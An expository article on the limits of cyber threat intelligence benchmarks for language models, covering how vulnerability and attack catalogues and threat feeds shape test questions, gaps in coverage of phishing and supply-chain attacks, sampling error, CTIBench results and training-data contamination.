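# Limits of cyber threat intelligence benchmarks for language models: source data and coverage of new attacks

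## How threat records become test questions

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is evidence about attackers, their methods and their targets, which defenders collect and analyse to protect their systems. Language models increasingly help with this work, and *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft Security Copilot as a product that builds them into analysts' routines. Researchers test how well models do this work with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. For example, a model might have to read a description of a software flaw and identify the type of programming mistake that caused it, or read a description of an intrusion and name the group responsible.

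Benchmark writers mostly start from existing records: public catalogues of vulnerabilities and attack techniques, reports by security companies, and threat feeds, which are regularly updated supplies of data on malicious addresses, files and campaigns. Benchmark results therefore depend partly on these records, a property called source dependence. This matters because the rules for making the records prevent them from being a fair cross-section of attacks. So a benchmark's coverage, meaning the share of the attacks of interest that it tests with enough questions to measure performance, can be much smaller than its number of questions suggests. The problem is greatest for AI-powered phishing, in which attackers use AI to write, personalise or run deceptive messages, calls or sites, and for supply-chain compromises, in which they reach their victims through software, updates or services that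 the victims already trust.

### One intrusion and its records

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes how a threat intelligence team works. A crawler gathers articles about new threats. Analysts reject the irrelevant ones and rank the rest by urgency (triage), then follow links and search for more evidence on each incident (deep search). Finally, they draft a report with technical traces, attacker techniques, a timeline and countermeasures, and keep searching until they find nothing more of use. One article usually takes them several hours.

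Suppose, in an invented case, that an engineering firm calls in such a team. One of the firm's Windows servers has been contacting an unfamiliar domain, sync.example, every night. The domain is an indicator of compromise, a trace that suggests an intrusion. Alone it proves little, since badly configured software also contacts odd addresses. The team then finds that the server runs a file-transfer program, and that someone sent the program a malformed request that made it write data past the end of a block of memory.

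That flaw has an entry in CVE, the public numbering system for known software vulnerabilities. Its number here is CVE-1900-12345, with a prefix that the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) reserve for examples. The rules require each record to name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw in prose, link to a public reference and give the flaw's type or cause. The type usually comes from CWE, a public list of software weaknesses, and this flaw's type is CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write".

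The next label is a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a standard scheme called CVSS. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that version 4 considers how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what privileges and user actions it needs, and how much damage it does to the vulnerable system and to others. The invented flaw scores 9.3 because an attacker can exploit it easily over the network, without a password or anyone's help, and gain full control of that one server. Many users get such scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where the US standards institute NIST adds severity scores, weakness types and other details to CVE records.

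"Attack vector" has a narrower meaning in CVSS than in ordinary usage, where it means the route by which an attack reaches its target, such as phishing. CVSS allows only four values: network, adjacent, local and physical. If an attacker emails a firm a document that exploits a flaw in its word processor, the CVSS attack vector is "local", because the flaw takes effect when someone opens the file on their own machine. CVSS reflects the email only by recording that the attack needs user interaction. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that uses the CVSS meaning, with network, local and physical as example answers, so a good result on it is not evidence that a model recognises phishing.

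Once inside, the attacker copies passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The team looks this up in MITRE ATT&CK, where its identifier is T1003.001. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker tactics (the goals) and techniques (the means), which the US non-profit MITRE compiles from observed attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of the catalogue for company networks has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 178 groups.

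The last task is threat actor attribution, which means naming the group responsible. A security company's report ties the domain to a Russian state-sponsored group that it calls APT29 and others call Cozy Bear or Nobelium. The team could hardly have identified the group from the password theft. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) found that only 52 of the groups in ATT&CK (34.2%) have a technique specific to them, while 111 (73.0%) have software specific to them. A combination of techniques may narrow the list of groups further, but one common technique is not enough to support a single name as the answer to a test question.

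### From the records to a score

*CTIConnect* is a convenient example of how a benchmark is built, because Cheng and colleagues describe each stage. Its 1,860 questions come from five sources: CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, CAPEC (a catalogue of attack patterns), and company threat reports.

The choice of sources sets the sampling frame, the list of cases from which a benchmark's questions are drawn. This excludes attacks that nobody described in public. ATT&CK relies mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CVE leaves out more by design because it catalogues weaknesses in products. A login with a stolen password normally produces no record, and neither does a phishing message that exploits only the reader's trust. The CVE Program also forbids its members to count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, and advises against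 assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. It lets members decide whether to assign a number to a product that someone has turned malicious, as in a supply-chain compromise. A benchmark that adds threat feeds and incident reports to the vulnerability databases, as Meng and colleagues do, can recover some of these attacks.

Benchmark developers often choose their source data partly for convenience. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from all fields and found that 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets and another 27.0% took some.

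For questions that require a model to combine several reports, Cheng and colleagues grouped 321 reports from 35 sources by attacker, malware family or campaign, then kept only the groups to which at least two companies had contributed. This filter makes sense for a test of combining sources, but it also removes every attack that only one company wrote up, which could easily include the engineering firm's intrusion.

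Filters on database fields can have the same effect for administrative reasons. Submissions to CVE rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer add details to every record, although it had processed nearly 42,000 in 2025. It now prioritises certain groups, including flaws in software that the US federal government uses (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. A benchmark that accepts only records with NIST's own score will now lose many recent flaws, and those that remain will lean towards the software NIST prioritises. Accepting the submitter's score would avoid part of this loss.

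Cheng and colleagues wrote the questions using a template for each of nine tasks, which fixed the instruction, the input and the form of the answer. The engineering firm's case would suit several of them. One template turns a CVE description into a question about its CWE entry. Another is for questions in which the model must identify the ATT&CK techniques in a passage from a report. No template covers whether the strange domain deserves attention, or what the firm should do that evening. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize multiple-choice tests because analysts almost never get to pick the attacker from a list.

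Each question then needs a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. For 1,139 of the questions in *CTIConnect*, the reference answers are official links between the databases, such as the link from a CVE record to its CWE entry. For the others, experts labelled passages or grouped reports by hand. A language model then discarded doubtful items, two practitioners checked the remainder and a senior analyst settled the disagreements. Cheng and colleagues go too far in describing the official links as inherently reliable, because the links guarantee only that an answer matched the database when it was copied, and databases change. In April 2026, for example, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced the split of the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so an older answer key that contains the original name is now out of date. Discarding doubtful items may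 also leave the benchmark with fewer unfamiliar attacks, because experts probably disagree about those more often.

The last step is scoring the model's answers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it is identical to the reference answer. *CTIConnect* compares identifiers for most tasks and combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model found. If the intruder at the engineering firm also did something for which ATT&CK has no entry, a model that detected it would have no identifier to give and would get no credit.

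*CTIConnect* also shows how closely a score can depend on the sources. On the tasks that link one database to another, ten models, the newest from 2025, averaged 4.5% from memory and 97% with a search method adapted to the databases. The same databases supplied both the reference answers and the material to search, so the 97% measures how well a model finds an existing entry, not how well it handles attacks that have no entry.

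### Three gaps

An attack can be missing from a benchmark for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

Some attacks are never recorded in the source data. If an engineering firm cleans its compromised server and tells nobody, no catalogue or report will contain the case, and a benchmark can't cover it without new evidence, however carefully its questions are written.

Sometimes a record exists, but the available labels don't cover what happened. If an intruder logged in with a password bought from a criminal, an incident report could describe that, but a test that accepts only CWE entries as answers would have no place for it. Labels also lag behind new attacks. MITRE notes that the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI. A benchmark from the year before could give such an attack only an older and perhaps vaguer label. Either new labels or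 free-text answers close this gap.

Sometimes both the record and the label exist, but the test has no scenario for the attack. ATT&CK has had an entry for supply-chain compromise for years, yet a benchmark that draws on ATT&CK can contain no question about it. This gap is the easiest to close, since only the questions need to be written, but it is easy to overlook because the list of sources looks complete.

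### What the score averages

A benchmark's overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a share *wᵢ* of the questions concerns attack type *i*, and the model answers a fraction *aᵢ* of those correctly, then

score = *w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + … + *wₖaₖ*

where the shares add up to 1. The accuracies belong to the model, but the shares come from the people who built the test. An invented benchmark shows how much the shares matter. The "field" column is the equally invented mix of attacks that some organisation faces.

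| Attack type | Share of benchmark | Share in the field | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 10% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 80% | 35% | 0.9 |
| Stolen credentials | 10% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Supply-chain compromise | 0% | 15% | unknown |

The benchmark score is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.86. With the shares seen in the field, the three tested types contribute 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.635. Supply-chain attacks, which are untested, make up the remaining 0.15, so the model's true accuracy is between 0.635 and 0.785. The published 0.86 therefore overstates its accuracy in this organisation even if it gets every supply-chain attack right.

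Reweighting, or recomputing the average with the field's shares, corrects the part of the error that comes from having too few phishing questions. It cannot narrow the range of 0.635 to 0.785, because there is no measured accuracy for supply-chain attacks to weight. Dropping the category and dividing 0.635 by the remaining 85% gives about 0.75, but this is right only if the model does as well on supply-chain attacks as it does on average on the others. The width of the range always equals the untested share of the field, here 15 percentage points, until someone tests the missing type or finds a good reason to expect a certain accuracy on it. Even this range is slightly optimistic, since it holds only if the phishing questions resemble the phishing that the organisation receives.

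### Sampling error

All these accuracies are also estimates from a limited number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the institute's guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the wider population, the simplest standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, that becomes

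standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. At an accuracy of 0.86, the standard error is 0.035 with 100 questions and 0.017 with 400. The usual 95% interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so roughly 0.79 to 0.93 in one case and 0.83 to 0.89 in the other. Four times as many questions halve the error. Many benchmarks give no such figure: Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of those they reviewed.

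The formula assumes that the questions are independent random draws from the population of interest, which is rarely true of a dataset chosen for convenience. The standard error is also much larger for a single attack type. Of 100 questions in the invented benchmark, only 10 concern phishing, and at an accuracy of 0.6 their standard error is 0.15. With 400 questions, 40 of them on phishing, it is still 0.08. Reweighting increases the effect of this error on the overall score because it raises the weight of phishing from 0.1 to 0.4. With 100 questions, the standard error of the 0.635 above is about 0.064, nearly twice that of the original score.

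## What threat feeds and published reports leave out

Nobody has a complete list of attacks, so it is hard to measure how many go unrecorded. Researchers mostly compare sources with each other instead. If two sources track the same threats but rarely list the same items, either both are missing a lot or much of what they list is wrong.

### Overlap, delay and errors in feeds

In the best-known comparison, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints between December 2017 and July 2018. They grouped the address feeds by purpose, such as scanning, password guessing or spam, and counted the addresses that appeared in only one feed in their group. These made up 73% of the scanning addresses, 88% of the password-guessing addresses and over 97% in the other four groups. Data from 2016 gave similar results.

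Low overlap between feeds isn't a measure of how much they all miss, but for scanning, Li and colleagues had something close to a full list to compare them with. It came from a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses that anyone scanning the internet indiscriminately will eventually probe. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scan feeds combined contained 1.7% of them. This comparison is a little unfair to the feeds, since their compilers may reasonably ignore small scanners. But even among scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds contained only about 10%.

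The feeds were also late and sometimes wrong. Most scan feeds listed a typical address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it. Of the 47 address feeds, 33 contained at least one address that was unreachable over the internet at the time, and others listed addresses belonging to GitHub or Dropbox. A benchmark that takes its "malicious" labels from such a feed will have these errors in its reference answers.

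Even expensive threat feeds can overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators for 22 groups that both claimed to track. Subscriptions in this market segment cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators, depending on the type, appeared in both feeds, even though the researchers counted each indicator as valid for 360 days to make overlap more likely. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one was on average more than a month behind, but this average is based on only 44 cases.

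These figures allow a rough estimate of coverage. Over five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If both had sampled the same threats independently, the second feed would cover about 13% of all indicators and the first about 1.3%. But the samples were probably not independent. Vendors with different customers and sensors overlap less than independent samples would, which makes their coverage look worse than it is, and vendors who read each other's reports overlap more.

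Threat feeds may have the weakest coverage of attacks that use new themes. In *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues studied a large community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

The newest figures come from *TIBlender* (2026), which describes a system for collecting indicators from social media. Of the 4,914 domains and web addresses it gathered in 31 days to compare with PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, 95.4% were not on the list. Some of these may be false alarms, since absence from a feed doesn't show that a site is malicious. The system was first to find only 18.7% of the items that it and six public feeds had both found.

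### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Feeds consist mostly of addresses and fingerprints. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of public sources, including government alerts and company research, in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*. They asked which sources had anything relevant to a confirmed attack, and how often the same sources produced records when no known attack followed. The design comes from epidemiology, where researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't. The cases were 54 attacks on hospitals, energy companies and other critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. The 12 controls were mostly severe vulnerabilities in equipment that such organisations use, for which no public report of damage appeared within 180 days.

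An attack had to meet three conditions to enter the corpus. An official source, such as a government advisory or a stock-market filing, had to confirm that the attack disrupted operations. The researchers had to date the attack to within a week. They also had to find at least one public record, from the day of the attack or earlier, that they could link to it, for example through a shared CVE number, malware family or attacker. For the count of attacks reached, they also accepted linked records from after the attack.

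| Source | Attacks with a linked record (of 54) | Controls with a linked record (of 12) | Median lead, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies' public research | 42 | 4 | 24 |
| US-CERT alerts (US government) | 15 | 0 | 32 |
| NVD | 11 | 11 | 62 |
| US list of exploited vulnerabilities, with joint advisories | 9 | 4 | 24 |
| VirusTotal (file-scanning service) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| British, German, French and Canadian agencies | 6 | 0 | 13 |
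| MalwareBazaar (malware samples) | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| ICS-CERT advisories (industrial equipment) | 4 | 8 | 420 |
| CERT-UA (Ukrainian government) | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| OTX (exchange for indicators) | 3 | 0 | 17 |

Company research covered by far the most attacks. The NVD had a linked record for only about a fifth of the attacks but for almost all the controls, which were mostly severe flaws. The NVD lists flaws whether or not anyone exploits them, so benchmark questions drawn from it sample known flaws and cover attacks only incidentally. The zeros in the table are uncertain, because with 12 controls a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

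A linked record also gives much less information than a warning would. The 2021 ransomware attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline counts as covered in advance because two company reports about DarkSide, the group behind it, appeared 270 and 16 days earlier. For Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that went on for years, the "attack date" is the date of a US government advisory, so the recorded lead of 259 days is the gap between two publications.

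The third entry condition, which excluded attacks that left no public trace beforehand, matters most for benchmarks. It guarantees that the sources together cover 100% of the corpus. It nearly excluded the 2023 MOVEit attack, in which criminals exploited a flaw in a file-transfer program before its maker had disclosed it. The NVD published its record of the flaw six days after the attacks began, and the case qualified only because the researchers dated that record to the first day of exploitation.

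Emeksiz and colleagues accept that their percentages are not detection rates for all attacks. Company research and US-CERT alerts together cover 50 of the 54 attacks, or 92.6%. If another 54 attacks had left no trace, the same two sources would cover 50 of 108, or 46%, but the ranking of the sources would not change. A defender can therefore use the study to choose between public sources, but not to estimate how many attacks all of them miss.

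Emeksiz and colleagues did not buy any paid feeds, and they suggest that these would have added little because the two vendors in the 2020 study overlapped so rarely. This argument fails because low overlap means that a customer who adds a second feed gets mostly new indicators, whatever their quality.

### Which attacks companies write up

Company research covered 42 of the 54 attacks, so coverage depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers* (2020), argue that public threat reports are mainly marketing. A company can't easily prove how well it protects its customers, so it demonstrates its skill by publishing an analysis of an impressive intrusion. This favours attacks that use a new technique, and victims who are prominent or resemble the company's customers, most of whom are in richer countries. Campaign groups and dissidents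 can rarely afford these companies' products, so the theory predicts that attacks on them will go unreported.

The three researchers tested this on 700 reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. According to a summary by the Greek news site iGuRu (2020), 82 of the company reports (13%) mentioned threats to civil society and only 22 focused on them, while most of the independent reports focused on such threats.

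The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because independent centres such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto deliberately look for attacks on civil society. Their share is therefore not a baseline for what companies should have found, and nobody knows the true share. Bouwman and colleagues also found that civil society was the third most common target in the two vendors' paid reports, after government and finance. Third place among 16 sectors is compatible with a share of about 13%, but it counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which companies ignore victims who can't pay. Perhaps companies describe these attacks to subscribers more often than to the public, in which case a benchmark built on public reports would still lack them.

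The geography of reported threats is just as hard to interpret. Maschmeyer's chart for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot* ranks the United States second to China as a location of reported threats to civil society. This may be because attackers focus on these countries or because researchers do. *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (2025) found that the same few countries, such as Russia, China and the United States, dominate the rankings of attack origins and targets. It also found that threat databases record location so unevenly that they are hard to compare.

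Some customers have noticed a national slant in vendors' reporting. A team leader at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that an American provider "will never report on US spying activities", and an interviewee in Japan found the market too centred on the United States. These are only two opinions, but an overlap study would miss this kind of omission if all the vendors it compared shared it.

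### From reports to ATT&CK labels

ATT&CK draws mainly on such reports, so it adds a second round of selection. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), an analysis of ATT&CK data by outside researchers, notes that the data contain only techniques that experts identified and reported. If an intruder used five techniques and the investigators noticed three, the other two are missing from the record of that attack.

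*From IOCs to Group Profiles* compared the April 2024 version of ATT&CK with Malpedia, an open catalogue of malware and attacker groups. ATT&CK cited 930 report URLs and Malpedia 15,699, with only 522 in common. ATT&CK described 152 groups and Malpedia 800. The difference may be partly because ATT&CK accepts contributions only from selected organisations. ATT&CK's contributors also missed some of the technique identifiers in the reports they cited. ATT&CK named no group that used 388 of its 839 techniques and sub-techniques.

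*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) gives an idea of how much of ATT&CK a sample of such reports covers. Das, Banik and colleagues collected 150 English-language reports from 2015 to 2026, mainly from ATT&CK's own references, keeping only reports with enough context and technical detail. They turned each report into a graph of attackers, tools, victims and behaviours, and matched every behaviour to an ATT&CK entry by hand. The 1,273 recorded behaviours matched only 269 of the 697 techniques and sub-techniques in the company-network part of ATT&CK. The most frequent included phishing, file encryption by ransomware, and the transfer of tools into a victim's network.

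The 150 detailed reports had an average of more than eight labelled behaviours each, but still left 61% of the catalogue without an example. More reports would reduce that figure, but they would not add behaviour that investigators never detected. If they came from the same references, they would also add little about attacks that only a Korean or Brazilian company had described in its own language. The dataset covers all 15 ATT&CK tactics, as its makers note, but it needs only one technique from a tactic to count that tactic as covered.

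The ATT&CK labels are also uncertain. Two researchers independently checked 25 of the reports, and their agreement on the labels was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After settling their differences, they changed or dropped 34 of the 147 labels, or 23%. If the labels in the other 125 reports were equally unreliable, about 260 more labels would need correcting. A benchmark that used the uncorrected labels would mark some correct answers wrong.

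Other collections are narrower. *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025) contains labelled reports on seven attacker groups, all from one library of material for simulating attacks. The stated total of 81 reports appears to count 12 reports on APT29 twice, once for each of two annotators. Many of the 116 techniques occur only once, so a model's accuracy on any of those would be measured on one example. The paper also lists the sources of 16 earlier datasets, six of which took their text from ATT&CK itself. That text is short and already organised by technique, unlike the reports analysts have to read.

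### One group, several names

Security companies also have no common list of threat actors, which complicates attribution. Each company groups intrusions by the evidence it has and names the groups itself. The vendors' indicators overlap so little that their groups probably don't match exactly. One company may combine two sets of intrusions that another keeps apart, and neither can easily check the other's grouping because much of the evidence is confidential.

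Bouwman and colleagues had this problem when they compared the two vendors. The vendors had attached a group name to 60% of their indicators, but the team could match only about 30% of the indicators to a group in a public table of equivalent names compiled by the security researcher Florian Roth.

If a benchmark's reference answer is APT29, exact matching marks the synonym Cozy Bear wrong, but a list of aliases fixes that. Names that only partly overlap in meaning are harder to score. Suppose company A uses one name for two sets of intrusions, and company B uses a separate name for each. If the alias list treats all three names as equivalent, a model that confuses B's two groups gets full marks. If the list links A's name to only one of B's, some correct answers count as errors. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* merged groups whenever they shared any name or alias, which is workable for counting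 groups but too loose for marking answers.

A report on one campaign may also list domains or malware associated with other groups, and a model may take the association as evidence of who was responsible. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) calls this co-mention bias. Test writers who take their clues from such a report can make the same mistake.

Even when the names are settled, the evidence may not identify a single group. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* combined both catalogues, then added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from the reports. Of the resulting 807 groups, 64% still had no recorded behaviour unique to them. When even a combination of behaviours fits several groups, the best answer is that the evidence is insufficient. An answer key that requires a name for every question would count that answer as an error.

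### The reply that analysts use the same sources

Human analysts work with these gaps too. Roy, Panaousis and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed how researchers and companies use ATT&CK and found that it is used in threat intelligence, intrusion detection, risk assessment and training. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals whose organisations all paid for threat intelligence, and 11 of them also used open sources. Their vendors' reports often cited public research. The interviewees worried less about missing threats than about wasting analysts' time on false alarms, so they may not regard limited coverage as a serious flaw.

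The objection justifies using public records to test how well a model handles public records. Analysts need to find the techniques in a company report and match a flaw to its CWE entry, and a benchmark can fairly rank models on such tasks. The objection does not justify claims about the share of attacks that a model would recognise, because a source can be incomplete even if analysts rely on it. It is also weaker for organisations unlike those that reports usually cover, such as a small charity or a firm whose attackers write in a language that few researchers read.

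Analysts also use sources that are not public. Nine of the 14 interviewees received information from sharing communities, and eight could question a vendor's staff directly. Analysts can also examine their own organisation's logs. They turn to these sources when an attack has no public trace, and a benchmark made only from public records does not test any of that work.

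## CTIBench: questions from public catalogues

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology believed *CTIBench* (2024) was the first benchmark of how well language models understand and reason about threat intelligence in general. Later benchmarks reuse several of its tasks, and security companies quote scores on it when they launch models. Nearly all of its 4,610 questions come from ATT&CK, CWE and the NVD.

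### The five tasks

| Task | Source | Questions | Reference answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mostly ATT&CK and CWE pages | 2,500 | One of four options | Accuracy |
| Root-cause mapping | NVD records from 2024 | 1,000 | CWE entry | Accuracy |
| Severity prediction | NVD records from 2024 | 1,000 | CVSS version 3 rating | Average error in the score |
| Technique extraction | ATT&CK descriptions of malware, half from 2024 | 60 | ATT&CK techniques | F1 |
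| Attribution | Security companies' reports | 50 | Name of the group | Share correct, and share at least plausible |

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the knowledge questions. The researchers gave it a page from a source such as ATT&CK and asked for questions suited to analysts with three to five years' experience. They then checked about 3,000 questions by hand, removed those with several right answers or none, and corrected mistakes in the answer key. They say 1,578 of the final questions came from MITRE, 750 from CWE, 40 from manual collection and 32 from standards. These counts add up to 2,400 rather than 2,500.

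Nobody had to write questions for root-cause mapping and severity prediction. The model gets the description from an NVD record and must predict another field of that record. Similarly, for technique extraction, both the text and the techniques come from ATT&CK's entry on a piece of malware. The metric, F1, penalises both wrong and missed techniques. Alam and colleagues count 397 "unique" techniques in the 60 descriptions, but this must be the total number of labels, because even ATT&CK's current catalogue for company networks has only 227 techniques.

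To test attribution, the researchers took reports that named a group, replaced the names of the group and its campaigns with a placeholder, and asked the model which group was responsible. Any known alias of the group counts as correct. A related group counts as plausible. For example, GPT-4 answered APT35 for a report on MuddyWater, another Iranian group.

### One record from source to score

In their conference slides, Alam and colleagues use one NVD record for two questions. Its description mentions a "use-after-free" in the Linux kernel, meaning that the program keeps using memory after releasing it. The reference answer for the root cause is CWE-416, named "Use After Free". A model can find this answer by matching the words in the description to the name, and it gets one point out of 1,000 for giving the identifier.

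The severity question is harder. According to the record, an attacker needs local access and a basic account but no help from a user. The attacker can crash the system but not read or change data. The CVSS formula turns this into a score of 5.5. A model that gets all this right but also predicts serious damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data arrives at 7.8, an error of 2.3. The benchmark averages these errors over all 1,000 records. The formula gives equal weight to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a model that predicts a data leak instead of a crash also arrives at 5.5 and has an error of zero, even though it has misunderstood what the flaw does.

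Other root-cause questions have no such verbal clue. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench*, a page of item-by-item results, includes a question about a SonicWall product that lets a remote user in with an "existing SSH key". The reference answer is CWE-1188, for insecure default settings. All five models answered incorrectly, and two chose the entry for hard-coded credentials, which fits the short description about as well.

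### Results from 2024 and 2026

The original test covered five models. GPT-4 did best on every task except severity prediction, where Gemini 1.5 had the lowest average error, 1.09 points. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) gives scores for newer models, including Cisco's own Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, but omits the attribution task.

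| Task (score in %) | GPT-4, 2024 | Llama 3 8B, 2024 | GPT-4.1, 2026 | GPT-5, 2026 | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 71.0 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 81.9 | 69.1 |
| Root-cause mapping | 72.0 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Technique extraction | 63.9 | 15.6 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 49.1 |
| Attribution (correct) | 52 | 28 | – | – | – |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current models may do better. The two teams also used different prompts and settings, so small differences between the 2024 and 2026 scores mean little. Even so, root-cause mapping scores barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while knowledge scores rose by 11 points. Perhaps many of the remaining mapping errors come from descriptions like SonicWall's, which don't determine a single answer. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini all scored between 72% and 73% on root-cause mapping. The standard error with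 1,000 questions is 1.4 points, so the task no longer separates the stronger general models.

The knowledge questions may have a similar problem. All five original models answered the same 293 questions incorrectly. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about 15 of the same questions. Alam and colleagues found that the 293 questions mostly concern mitigations and attackers' tools, and the models may share gaps in their knowledge of these topics. But some questions are faulty. All five models missed one on the Stanford page that asks for the ATT&CK identifier of "System Information Discovery" and offers T1425 to T1428. The question doesn't specify the platform. The reference answer, T1426, is right for mobile devices, but the identifier for company networks is T1082, which is not an option.

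The attribution scores are much less precise because there are only 50 reports. GPT-4's score of 52% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 66%, so its lead over GPT-3.5, at 44%, could easily be due to chance.

### What the catalogues allow and exclude

The catalogues give nearly every question a definite answer that a program can check. Only attribution needed people to look at the responses. Running all five tasks took GPT-4 about 2.2 million tokens (word fragments) of input and output, which is cheap. Repeated runs also agree closely. When Yang and colleagues ran each task five times, the standard deviation for GPT-5 on root-cause mapping was 0.2 percentage points. Since the data are public, anyone can repeat a comparison or look for faulty questions. All this helps a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model is better or worse at classifying vulnerabilities.

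Alam and colleagues acknowledge that CTIBench covers only a limited subset of threat intelligence work, and only in English. They also suggest that vulnerability descriptions often lack the detail needed to judge the required privileges or the damage to data, which would limit any model's accuracy on severity. Cheng and colleagues add that the original evaluation covered few models and made them answer from memory, without a search tool. The criticism about memory is slightly unfair to the technique task, because its prompt lists all the identifiers.

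The mix of questions narrows coverage further. Only 110 of the 4,610 questions (2.4%) give the model a malware description or campaign report to analyse. Alam and colleagues report each task separately, but the Stanford page ranks models by their mean score over 5,483 items, so the 50 attribution reports can count for at most 1% of a model's score.

The 2,000 vulnerability questions leave out phishing that exploits no software flaw, because the NVD doesn't cover it. Some knowledge questions and malware descriptions probably draw on ATT&CK's entries for phishing and supply-chain compromise, but Alam and colleagues don't report accuracy by type of attack. Someone could sort the public questions and calculate it, but the figure for phishing would mostly measure knowledge of ATT&CK's entry, which is different from recognising a phishing message.

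### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or of texts that answer them, in a model's training data. CTIBench's questions have been online since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. Even a model that wasn't trained on the questions was probably trained on some of the catalogues they came from. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this derivative contamination. They consider it endemic in fields such as cybersecurity, where someone has to publish the facts before a test can use them, and point out that keeping the questions secret does not prevent it.

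How much this matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. Training on ATT&CK before answering questions about it is just the preparation a human analyst would do. But if a model has memorized the CWE entry for a particular CVE record, its correct answer doesn't show that it could classify a new flaw. Hiding the group's name in the attribution task achieves little if the model was trained on the original report.

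Makers of security models deliberately train on these sources. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco built the training data for its first Foundation-Sec model. The team dropped most of its quality filters after finding that they removed pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases. It also repeated material on attackers' techniques to give it more weight. However, the team notes that the language filter of FineWeb, a large public web dataset, would exclude CVE descriptions, so general models may have been trained on less of the catalogues than one might assume.

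Alam and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by choosing vulnerability records from 2024, after the training data of their five models ended. That protection has expired for models with newer training data. The researchers also compared older and newer material to see whether memory helped:

- **Root-cause mapping:** Four of the five models did slightly worse on records from 2021, which they could have seen, than on those from 2024.
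- **Technique extraction:** Four models did better on the older descriptions and Gemini 1.5 did better on the newer ones. The researchers considered most of the differences insignificant.
- **Attribution:** GPT-4 was correct on 58% of the older reports and 42% of the newer ones. The researchers took the general pattern as a sign of some memorisation, but these percentages correspond to 18 of 31 reports and 8 of 19, a difference that chance could easily produce.

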